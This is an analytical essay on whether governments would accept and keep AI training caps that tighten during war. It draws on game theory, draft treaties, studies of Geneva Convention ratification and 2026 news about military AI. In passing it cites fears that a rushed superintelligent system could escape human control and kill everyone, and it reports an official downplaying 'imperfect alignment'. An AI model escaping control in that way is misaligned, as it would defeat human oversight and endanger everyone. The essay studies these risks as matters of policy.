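# Would states keep AI limits that tighten in wartime?

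## What it means for AI limits to tighten in war

A war-tightening limit is a rule in an international agreement that restricts the development or use of artificial intelligence (AI) more strictly during armed conflict than in peace. Supporters argue that governments are most eager to rush AI development when they are fighting, so a limit that loosened then would fail when it mattered most. But governments also gain the most from breaking the agreement in wartime, so they may not believe their rivals' promises to keep it. No such rule is in force, and no published draft appears to contain one, so the discussion relies on an invented example.

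Suppose two states, A and B, both train large AI models. They agree to cap each training run at 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform. They also agree that if they go to war with each other, the cap will drop to 10^23 FLOP until the war ends. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 10^24 cap in a full draft treaty. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The tenfold wartime cut is hypothetical.

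The wartime cut is large but not crippling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year as algorithms improved. At that pace, the models a state could train under the wartime cap would be roughly two years behind those it could train under the peacetime cap, and two more years of research on algorithms would close the gap. In a long war, the restriction would lose its effect unless the agreement also covered research.

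A and B could instead have written the wartime clause to keep the cap at 10^24, or to relax it to 10^25 or remove it once fighting began. Under a cap that relaxes, a state at war has little left to violate. Under a constant cap, a state complies by carrying on as before and has to start something new to cheat. Under a tightening cap, a state may have to act to comply. If a laboratory in A is halfway through a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP on the day war starts, it has to stop, and A is in breach if its government does nothing. Officials would have to order the stop in the first days of a war, probably against military advice.

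Somebody also has to decide when the lower cap applies. Carayannis and Draper (2022) observe in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* that few states declare war these days. A clause that required a declaration might therefore never take effect. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 avoid this problem by applying to any armed conflict between their parties, even if one of them denies that a state of war exists. A and B could borrow that wording, but they could still argue over whether a blockade, border clash or cyberattack counted as armed conflict. Each would also have a reason to call the fighting something less than war while its own training runs were under way.

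### Why the promise is hard to believe

Defection means breaking an agreement for advantage while the other side keeps it. If A trains at 10^24 FLOP during the war while B stays at 10^23, A gets the better model and B gets nothing for its restraint. A's temptation is that immediate gain. No court or police force can enforce an agreement between two warring states, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing. Each state must keep it out of self-interest, because it would lose more from the other's response and the end of later cooperation than it would gain by cheating. A's promise is a credible commitment if B can see that A will still have this incentive when war comes.

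It is not obvious why A would comply. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a computing cap signed by the NATO states and China, and assumes that the signatories cannot switch off one another's chips. Their main reason to comply would then be the damage a violation would do to their reputation. Finke adds that reputation matters most when states still expect gains from trade with each other. A state at war with B has probably already lost B's trade, so the remaining damage would be to its standing with allies and neutrals.

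*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* makes a more hopeful argument. It is a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. If a government understood that this technology would kill everyone, the page argues, it would have no incentive to rush ahead and would want to help enforce a ban. Scher and colleagues, who also fear this outcome, concede that neither Washington nor Beijing feared it enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

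Even if both governments came to fear extinction from AI, that fear would support the peacetime cap much better than the wartime cut. A and B had both accepted training runs between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP as tolerable in peacetime. A state that resumed them during a war would gain a military advantage without, by its own earlier judgement, risking extinction. Anyone who wants the lower cap therefore needs a separate reason why the same run is more dangerous in wartime, such as hurried testing or absent inspectors, and A's leaders would have to keep believing that reason while they were losing ground.

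The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the classic account of promises that fail in this way in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, so its best plan is to refuse to pay for dams and levees there. People build anyway, because they can see that once the houses are standing, the government will do better to protect them than to let them flood. The government then builds the levees. Its plan was best when it made it but no longer best when the time came to carry it out, even though nobody lied or changed their values. Economists call this time inconsistency.

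A's promise has the same structure. In peacetime, A does best by promising the cut, since B promises one in return. Once the two are fighting, A does best by continuing to train, and B can predict this before either signs. The war case is harder than the flood plain, partly because the householders benefit when their government gives way, whereas B may lose battles if A does. Also, Kydland and Prescott suggested institutions that make policy rules slow and difficult to change, but they made an exception for emergencies, and the wartime cut applies only in an emergency.

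Thomas Schelling had already described a way out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he showed that a bargainer can gain by giving up options or making them worse for himself. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so is useless, since both know he would pay $17,000 if he had to. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third person and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, buying at $17,000 would leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying at all, so the seller has to believe him.

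Schelling's buyer binds himself in order to get a lower price from the seller, and A would use the same mechanism to reassure B. A needs an arrangement, visible to B, that would leave A worse off if it trained above 10^23 FLOP in wartime. The buyer had a third party to collect on the bet and a court to enforce it, but A would have neither in a war with B, because both states are large enough to ignore outsiders.

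### Limits on development, use and deployment

How strong the temptation is, and how easily B could catch A, depends on what the agreement restricts. A limit on development restricts what a state may train, as A and B's cap does. A limit on military use restricts what its forces may do with a system, for example whether a drone may choose its own target. A limit on deployment, which means putting a finished model into service for soldiers or anyone else, might restrict which models run and on how many chips.

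A state that breaks a limit on military AI gains an advantage immediately. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach. An army that gave this up when fighting began would be weaker the same day. Its enemy would struggle to tell a drone flown by a pilot from one that had just started steering itself, so it would often have to guess whether the army had kept its word.

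Training a model at the scale of this cap is quick. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips, working at half their rated speed, would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days. At the price that Scher and colleagues give for 2025, those chips would cost about $31 million, which is trivial for a government at war. Turning the new model into something that troops or intelligence officers can use takes longer, so the longer a government expects a war to last, the more tempted it will be to cheat on training.

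Training is also supposed to be easy to monitor. Scher and colleagues call verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier developers need thousands of them. A lower cap weakens that argument. Their draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, since they expect an illegally large run on so few chips to be impractically slow. At half its peak speed, such a cluster would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only five months to reach 10^23. (Scher and colleagues already accept the shorter time for post-training, the further training of an existing model, which they would cap at 10^23.) To police the wartime cap as closely as the peacetime one, A and B would have to monitor much smaller clusters, just when each is least willing to let the other's inspectors in.

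Deployment can be hard to monitor because an outsider may see a data centre without knowing what its chips are doing. Scher and colleagues' monitoring starts by trying to tell whether chips are training a new model or running an old one, and their draft lets states keep using the models they have. Armies already rely on such models. Mother Jones reports that Israel's forces used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, and that the Pentagon has used Anthropic's Claude in the war against Iran. A deployment limit that tightened in war would take tools like these away from the people using them, which is much harder than not training a new model.

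*The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects to computing caps altogether. It argues that a model becomes a weapon when somebody develops, modifies or deploys it for military effect, whatever hardware it came from. A cap on computation would therefore miss small systems built to kill and burden large harmless ones. It recommends that regulators follow the law of armed conflict and look at intended use and foreseeable effects. This criticism of A and B's cap is fair if they mean to restrain weapons. It has less force if they mean to prevent superintelligence, for which the size of a training run is a crude but usable proxy. Intended use is also one of the hardest things for a state to check inside an enemy's armed forces.

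### What exists in December 2026

As far as public records show, no treaty limits the development of frontier AI, the most capable current models. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but Article 3 excludes national defence.

The United Nations talks in Geneva cover autonomous weapons, so even a successful agreement would limit only military use of AI, not training. In November 2026 the delegates agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries had pushed for quick adoption of binding rules, but the United States, Israel and Russia opposed them, and the convention requires unanimity.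 All three have been at war during the talks or shortly before, which is some evidence that states at war oppose even a limit on use that stays the same in peace and war.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI after their September summit. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and said it would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which reproduces both sides' official wording. The two texts otherwise nearly match. In both, the governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he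 also expected exchanges on how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In one sentence, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he went from "any military decisions" to "major military actions". An agreement that covered only major actions would leave most battlefield uses unrestricted. Xi said publicly that AI should always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which took the statement from the Xinhua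 news agency. If the understanding is real, it is a constant limit on use. Bessent described no means of checking it, and he said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead.

Other governments and the UN have so far only asked for talks. Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety in September, though its foreign minister thought it was too late to ask for a pause, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. At a summit in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to start discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He wanted the framework in place by next year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight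 of AI risks*.

The only terms for a treaty on AI development itself are in drafts that no government has adopted. Scher and colleagues' draft would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Some 2025 models had already passed that level, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as much. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need a report beforehand, with all code and data, and written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Clusters of more than 16 H100s would have to be housed in monitored facilities, and the parties would restrict research into better algorithms. A council of the United States and China would govern the arrangement by consensus.

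None of these training caps changes when war breaks out. As written, though, two of the draft treaty's procedures could tighten its limits in a war between the United States and China, its two main parties, apparently without anyone having planned it. If either country's inspectors withheld approval of runs, as they may, or went home, no run above 10^22 FLOP could lawfully start in either country. The working cap would then fall a hundredfold, further than A and B agreed to. The head of the treaty's technical body could also lower the thresholds at once for security reasons, but only for thirty days, after which either country could veto the change.

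*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version from If Anyone Builds It, has the same caps, also unchanged by war, and lets a party withdraw on twelve months' notice. But it has a new international agency review runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and a run may go ahead if the agency neither responds nor asks for more time within 30 days. If war paralysed the agency, these runs would continue.

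Other proposals for conditional limits use triggers other than war. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* recommends restrictions that start when models come close to posing a global threat. Finke's conditions for loosening a computing cap include a fixed term, progress in safety research and an absence of AI incidents, but not war. Carayannis and Draper want a treaty to limit war itself, so that superintelligence does not arrive while states still fight. The closest existing rule to a limit that tightens in war is a clause in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, noted by Finke, that prevents a party to an armed conflict from completing its withdrawal until the conflict ends. The clause keeps an existing limit in place during a war but does not tighten it.

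## Why a government would sign such limits, and why it might refuse

The argument for signing is that, without an agreement, A and B would both rush to build better AI in a war and would test it less. A system built in a rush could harm the state that built it as well as its enemy. The time to agree is before a war, when neither state can be sure which of them would win such a race and each therefore gains by giving it up, as long as the other does too.

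*Towards mutually assured cooperation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, comes closer to this idea than the draft treaties do. It recommends transparent ways to slow or pause AI development during disputes, to remove the risk of nuclear-scale escalation. Such a promise is easier to keep during a dispute than during a war, when states are losing soldiers or territory.

### Whether war speeds up AI

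The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the standard example of a wartime rush. The US Army took it on in 1942, and by August 1945 three bombs had exploded. Its engineers started building full-scale factories for several ways of making bomb material before they knew which would work. At Hanford in Washington state, operators also risked other people's health to get plutonium sooner. They processed reactor fuel before its radioactive iodine had decayed, and the iodine drifted over nearby farms.

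The same war had the opposite effect in Germany. Early in 1942 the German army concluded that nuclear fission would not produce a weapon in time to affect the fighting. It gave up control of the research, which stayed small. Wartime leaders seem to speed up the projects they expect to be useful before the war ends, and to take resources from the others. They could favour training an AI model, since a run at A and B's peacetime cap takes only weeks.

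Recent evidence also suggests that a government in a hurry will cut checks on AI. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, promised a "wartime approach" to people and policies that slowed military AI, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He listed testing and evaluation among the barriers to remove. In a memo quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, he told commanders that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers intend.

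Hegseth said this several weeks before the United States went to war with Iran, so competition with China was enough to produce the attitude that war is supposed to produce. This helps the case for limiting AI in general but weakens the case for a limit that tightens in wartime, because if governments already rush in peacetime, war makes less difference to how they behave.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, raises a similar problem. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its model for mass surveillance of Americans or to develop weapons that fire without human involvement. On 24 February Hegseth told the company's chief executive that the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare the firm a supply chain risk, or force it to adapt the model under the Defense Production Act, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*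 (2026). He declared the firm a supply chain risk three days later, hours before the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran, according to Duffy's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. The government was therefore fighting a limit on military use when it was about to rely on the technology in combat. The timing does not show that the coming war caused the break, because the contract dispute was already under way.

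Others expect a major war to slow AI down, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum essay, argues that China might attack the island before either Beijing or Washington takes advanced AI very seriously. It cites one estimate that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, and another that world processor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. These estimates differ so much that they support little more than the claim that a war would slow AI down. Bloomberg Economics put the cost of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan at about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world output, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

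The Iran war has already shown some of this on a smaller scale. Iranian attacks stopped production at a complex in Qatar that supplied about 30% of the world's helium, which chipmakers need, according to Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026). Iran also struck three Amazon data centres in the Gulf in one week, Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Between them, Iran and the United States have attacked at least five data centres in the region, according to Egypt Independent. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that it is a mistake to conclude that the strikes ended the Gulf states' AI ambitions.

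A chip shortage would matter most to companies training the largest models, and much less to A and B. Even after years without new chips, a large state would still have the thousand or so H100s needed for a training run at the peacetime cap. So the shortage would not restrict A and B the way the wartime cut would.

A slower pace of AI development would not make governments more careful. The forum essay predicts that if leaders came to see AI as decisive during a war over Taiwan, governments would attack chip factories and data centres, start secret crash projects and leave little room for safety research. War could therefore slow the development of the most advanced AI while making the systems that governments did build more dangerous. The argument for signing can still hold if war slows AI development, but it depends on war making governments less cautious.

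### Whether a rushed system would harm both sides

*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states racing to deploy a technology that poses a risk to both. Each state may cut corners on safety because it fears that its rival will deploy first and take the benefits. An agreement to slow down can leave both better off, since each gives up some speed but faces less danger from the other's haste.

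How far this applies to A and B depends on what goes wrong. If some researchers are right that a superintelligent system could escape human control and kill everyone, it would not matter which side built it. But if A rushed a targeting system into use, the system might mistake a bus for a troop carrier, and most of the dead would be on B's side. A's reputation would suffer somewhat and it might face retaliation, but B would suffer much more.

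In peacetime A has reasons to care about harm to B, since B buys A's goods and A's citizens may live there. During a war A is trying to hurt B, so danger that falls only on B is no longer a reason for A to hold back, and some generals would count it as a benefit. The case for signing has to rest on harm that A itself would suffer, for example from an uncontrollable system, an accidental nuclear escalation or weapons that attack its own troops.

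Some experts also doubt that going slower is safer. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, Sarah Kreps argues that developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) faster could make relations between rivals more stable. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. A government that accepted her argument would see little reason to sign. A government that feared losing control of AGI would reply that stable relations between states don't help if neither state can control the AGI it has built.

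### Whether either side knows who would win

Suppose that winning the wartime AI race is worth 100 to A, losing it is worth -100, and expected accidents from racing reduce A's payoff by 10, whoever wins. If A thinks its chances of winning are even, racing is worth -10 on average, so it should sign. If A thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, racing is worth 60 - 40 - 10 = 10 on average, so it should refuse.

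More generally, let V be both the value of winning and the damage from losing, H the expected harm from accidents, and q the chance that A wins. Racing is worth (2q − 1)V − H to A, so A signs if q is below 1/2 + H/(2V). In the example, that threshold is 55%. If H were 50 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 75%, and a state fairly confident of winning would still sign. This assumes that both states would keep the promise.

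The states might also disagree about the odds. If A and B each think they have a 60% chance of winning, both refuse to sign. Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars tend to begin when both sides are optimistic about the outcome. The same optimism would keep governments from signing limits on how they fight.

The United States and China have some idea which of them is ahead in AI today. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, Dodge and Hochberg say that China trails in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them, and conclude that a general slowdown would help China. American officials who agreed would put their country's chances of winning a race well above even.

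A war over Taiwan would make the odds harder to judge. The forum essay on Taiwan leaves open who would come out ahead, because the United States and China both depend on the island's chips. The United States would still have TSMC's plant in Arizona and whatever Intel could produce, and it would almost certainly stop selling chips to China, so it might keep its lead. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, another forum discussion, fears that losing Taiwan would leave the two countries roughly level. Neither would then have enough of a lead to give some of it up for safety.

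American leaders may be confident of winning an AI race in 2027, but an agreement with no end date would also cover a war in 2040, when China might be ahead. To sign, they would have to value protection in 2040 enough to give up an advantage now, and few politicians expect to be in office that long.

### What a state would give up

The state that leads in AI would give up its best advantage when it most needed it. If state A has better AI and state B has more ships and soldiers, a wartime cut that applies only to AI leaves B's advantage in place. The United States has planned for such a war. In 2023 it announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said its purpose was to overcome China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people.

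In *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, Pearson finds that neither Washington nor Beijing appears willing to give up a technological advantage for the sake of precaution. A leader might want something in return, such as a limit on the other side's missiles. But that demand would turn a narrow AI agreement into a much harder negotiation about the whole military balance.

The wartime cut would hurt A less than this suggests if A had already accepted the peacetime cap. A would already have agreed not to use its wealth to train bigger models than B, but it would keep any lead in algorithms. If A's methods were one year ahead, then at the threefold yearly improvement cited earlier, A could get as much from 10^23 FLOP as B could from 3 × 10^23. Lowering the cap for both would not change that ratio. A leader that wants to protect its position therefore has more reason to refuse the whole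 agreement than to accept the peacetime cap and reject the cut.

Smaller states may also rely on AI to make up for having fewer soldiers. Ukraine has about a quarter of Russia's population and depends heavily on drones, including some that steer themselves to the target. A wartime ban on that software would help the side with more soldiers. A training cap would affect Ukraine much less, because training a drone's steering software takes far less than 10^23 FLOP. Ukraine might still object if the cap weakened the models that its allies use to help it.

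### Whether China would cheat

A state that obeys its own laws also has to ask whether its rival would do the same. Dodge and Hochberg claim that China wants AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat. They argue that treaties have legal force in the United States, so American companies would more or less obey the limits, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare China to Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and to the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

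They also say that meaningful verification is almost impossible against a hostile government, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could see. They propose instead that the United States move as fast as possible and deny China the chips, tools and expertise it needs.

Their evidence about Chinese intentions is weaker than their confidence suggests. The examples they cite of China's own conduct involve trade agreements, chip smuggling and cyber-espionage. These are reasons for distrust, but none is a breach of an arms treaty. China could also want limits because it is behind, the other motive they propose, and a state that is behind can benefit from an agreement everyone keeps.

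The argument about verification is strongest against limits on use, but A and B's cap is on training, and the MIRI researchers designed their monitoring to locate and count the chips that training needs. Dodge and Hochberg say that computing time cannot be inspected or capped, yet their policy requires the United States to track the same chips and keep them away from China. If better enforcement can make that possible, as they believe, inspectors with access to declared data centres should have an easier task.

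(By the authors' own account, the AI model Claude wrote most of the section that contains this verification argument, and they edited it. That is a reason to check its facts, but the argument has to be answered on its merits.)

Chip smuggling is the best evidence against signing. Singapore has charged three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips and went somewhere other than their stated destination. A Reuters review that Dodge and Hochberg cite found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Inspectors could miss a thousand H100s hidden outside the declared data centres, and that many would be enough to exceed A and B's wartime cap tenfold.

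The difference between the two legal systems would also shrink in a war. Even before the Iran war began, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which shows how much power an American government has over its AI companies. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that American courts would stop a president from secretly training a forbidden model during a war. Some of the difference would remain, because leaks are more likely in the United States than in China. But if each side expected the other to cheat only in wartime, both might sign the constant cap without the wartime cut.

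### Strict terms and wide membership

Even governments that want limits have to choose how strict to make them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that many treaties require little more of states than they would have done anyway. This helps explain why other scholars had found that states usually keep their treaties, even when nobody punishes violations. Downs and his co-authors called an agreement deep if it requires its members to act very differently from how they otherwise would. The deeper the agreement, the more a state gains by cheating, and the stronger the enforcement has to be.

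If A and B promised never to train above 10^30 FLOP in wartime, they would comply perfectly and nothing would change, because neither could reach that level anyway. The cut to 10^23 is deep because both would want to train above it. It is also deepest during a war, when most of the ordinary means of enforcement, such as cutting off trade, are gone. On this reasoning, governments will either refuse to sign or ask for weaker terms until the limit no longer restricts them much.

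This creates a trade-off between strict terms and wide membership, because terms that suit the keenest states will put off the reluctant ones. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by the same three scholars, suggested that a group could start with its most committed members and admit others later, which would keep its rules stricter than if everyone had negotiated them together. That may work for fisheries or trade, but it is less useful for frontier AI, where the United States and China matter most and have to join at about the same time. Forty committed states without large AI developers could do little about training, though they could stop companies from moving their chips to a country outside the agreement.

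Another way to attract members is to let them relax their obligations when keeping them becomes too painful. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modeled such escape clauses in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). In the model, two governments set trade barriers year after year, and each occasionally faces unexpected pressure at home to protect an industry. An escape clause lets a government raise its barriers temporarily if it accepts a penalty agreed in advance. If the penalty is too light, governments use the clause all the time, and if it is too heavy, they break the agreement instead. With the right penalty, the agreement lasts longer and governments are more willing to sign it.

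A limit that tightens in wartime is an escape clause in reverse, because states must accept stricter terms when they are under the most pressure to loosen them. In formal models of cooperation, the best terms are often looser when the temptation to cheat is higher, and the next section explains why. So if Rosendorff and Milner's result carries over, the wartime cut would make A and B's agreement harder to sign than a constant cap. They could soften it by letting a state stay at the peacetime cap during a war in exchange for a burdensome concession, such as more intrusive inspections. But in a tariff dispute, one of the two governments is usually under little enough pressure to check that the other has made its concession. War puts both under pressure at the same time, and both would probably use the exemption.

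Wide membership can also make a treaty look more powerful than it is. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that promised under the International Monetary Fund's rules not to restrict payments for foreign trade were more likely to leave those payments free. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein reexamined that promise with a statistical method that allowed for unmeasured differences between states that signed and those that did not. She concluded that the promise itself had little effect, and that governments mostly complied because of the conditions that had led them to sign. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins disagreed in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They compared signatories with similar states that had not signed, and still found that the commitment had an effect.

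This dispute affects how much we can learn from a peacetime treaty about whether governments would keep a wartime one. If the states that sign expect no war or have no advanced AI to limit, their compliance is weak evidence of how the agreement would affect A and B. Some states may also sign sincerely and leave when the danger grows, as several of Russia's neighbours have done with the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

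### Who ratified the Geneva Conventions

Governments that have experienced war might be keener on rules that reduce its horrors. Wallace (2012), in *Regulating Conflict*, tested this on the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians, and on two additional protocols of 1977. Protocol I extended the rules on international wars to anti-colonial struggles and protected guerrillas, and Protocol II covered civil wars.

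A government could plausibly sign or refuse. The Crimean War and later conflicts made Tsarist Russia more interested in civilising warfare, and the tsar helped to convene the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. But Wallace notes that after the First World War several officials hesitated to ban chemical weapons that might end a future war sooner. Victors and losers alike also avoided serious limits on bombing from the air, which then looked like the weapon of the future, much as AI now does to many governments.

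Wallace used event-history analysis, a statistical method for studying both whether something happens and how long it takes. For each year until 2000, he estimated the chance that each government that had not yet ratified would do so. His main measure was how much war the country had taken part in over the previous ten years, counting wars between states for the Conventions, insurgencies for Protocol I and civil wars for Protocol II. He also controlled for other influences, including democracy, wealth, recent military disputes and how many other states had ratified.

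| Treaty | Countries studied | Yearly chance of ratifying for a typical country | Change with more experience of war | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions (1949) | 125 | 14% | −12 percentage points | −18 to −0.2 |
| Additional Protocol I (1977) | 145 | 4% | −5 percentage points | −7 to −3 |
| Additional Protocol II (1977) | 145 | 3% | −2 percentage points | −5 to +5 |

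The change compares a country near the low end of war experience with one near the high end, so it can be larger than the typical country's yearly chance of ratifying. States that had fought more were slower to ratify the Conventions and Protocol I, though the result for Protocol II could easily be due to chance. Winning also seemed to make states slower to ratify the Conventions. Germany and Japan ratified them soon after regaining their independence, while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took several years longer.

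The result for the Conventions is less secure than it looks. Wallace found that states that had broken the laws of war more often were more likely to ratify them, and he gave states that had not fought the same score as states with perfect conduct. In his estimates, the effect of violations can cancel out the effect of war experience. A country that spent three of the previous ten years in one war, fought it to a draw and scored 4 on his 16-point scale of violations would be about as likely to ratify as a country that had stayed at peace. Among only the states that had fought, the effect of war experience was in the same direction but statistically weaker, perhaps because Wallace had far fewer cases.

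Protocol I gives better evidence, because there he measured abuses separately for all countries, whether or not they had fought, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Governments that had recently fought insurgents were reluctant to accept a treaty that protected insurgents. The United States refused to ratify it in 1987, in large part because of its experience in Vietnam. These governments seem to have objected to particular rules that would have restricted them in the kind of war they knew. A and B's wartime cut would give governments a similar reason to object.

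Wallace's other results are a little more encouraging. Countries that had recently been in military disputes short of war were not noticeably slower to ratify the Conventions. If that holds for AI, tension between the United States and China need not prevent an agreement, though America's war with Iran might make it harder. Nearly every state had ratified the Conventions by 2000, so experience of war delayed ratification but did not prevent it. However, fifty years may be too long to wait for the last states to join an AI treaty.

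Wallace found that states with worse conduct ratified the Conventions sooner. By the reasoning of Downs and his co-authors, the states with the best conduct should have been the quickest to ratify, since they had the least to change. One possible explanation is that some governments signed because they did not expect the rules to restrain them. A could therefore infer very little about B's plans from B's signature on the wartime cut.

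### Who endorsed the 2026 text on military AI

Governments recently had a chance to show whether they supported limits on military AI without binding themselves legally. On 4 and 5 February 2026, 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. The summit's declaration, "Pathways to Action", contained 20 principles. They affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, thorough testing and the sharing of some information about national oversight.

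Only 35 countries endorsed the declaration that day, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI in military*. The number had reached 40 by late February, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. A later list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 countries, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Pakistan, Turkey and Ukraine, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel.

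Earlier texts attracted more support. RSIS counts more than 50 endorsements for the 2023 declaration and more than 60 for the 2024 one. The United States endorsed both. RSIS says China endorsed the first, but the Reuters report in The Straits Times says China joined neither.

One explanation for the decline is that fewer states will sign a stricter text. The new text, published by REAIM (2026), said it was time to start putting the earlier principles into practice. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. But politics had also changed. Delegates blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, and RSIS mentions the dispute over Greenland. We can't tell from the numbers alone which mattered more.

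Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described the choice as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrain themselves while their adversaries press ahead. The Netherlands endorsed the text anyway, and so did Ukraine, in the middle of a war. Ukraine's endorsement is weak evidence against Wallace's finding, because it did not require Ukraine to give up any drones. A text that took weapons away from Ukraine's army would be a better test.

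China's absence counts against Dodge and Hochberg's argument, because a government that planned to sign agreements and ignore them could have endorsed this one without constraining itself. They could reply that a non-binding text would not have slowed the United States down either, so China had nothing to gain by endorsing it.

Other groups have the same gap in their membership. In September 2026, 22 countries called for AI to remain under human control, without the United States or China, according to Executive Digest's Portuguese report *22 países querem inteligência artificial 'sob controlo humano'* (2026). In July, 29 countries including Russia and Brazil signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China promotes, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Dodge and Hochberg see that organisation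 as a way for Beijing to write the rules. If many in Washington agree, the United States and China, whose wartime promises matter most, are unlikely to make those promises through it.

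## When the gain from cheating outweighs the loss

Suppose A and B have signed and are now at war. Economists use repeated games to study the choice between complying and cheating. In these games, the same players face the same decision in every period and can react to what the other did before.

The temptation is g, and each state is better off by b in every period if both hold back than if both race. A state's discount factor d, between 0 and 1, measures how much it values the next period relative to the present one. If a period is a year and d is 0.9, a benefit next year counts for 90% as much as the same benefit today, and one the year after counts for 81%.

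Assume that if B catches A cheating, both race from then on. By cheating, A gains g this year and loses b in every later year. In today's terms those losses are worth db + d²b + d³b and so on, which adds up to d/(1 − d) × b. A therefore keeps the limit as long as

g ≤ d/(1 − d) × b

With b = 2 and d = 0.9, the future loss is 9 × 2 = 18. If the temptation is 5 in peacetime, A complies. If it is 30 in wartime, A cheats, and so does B, which faces the same sum. (These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.)

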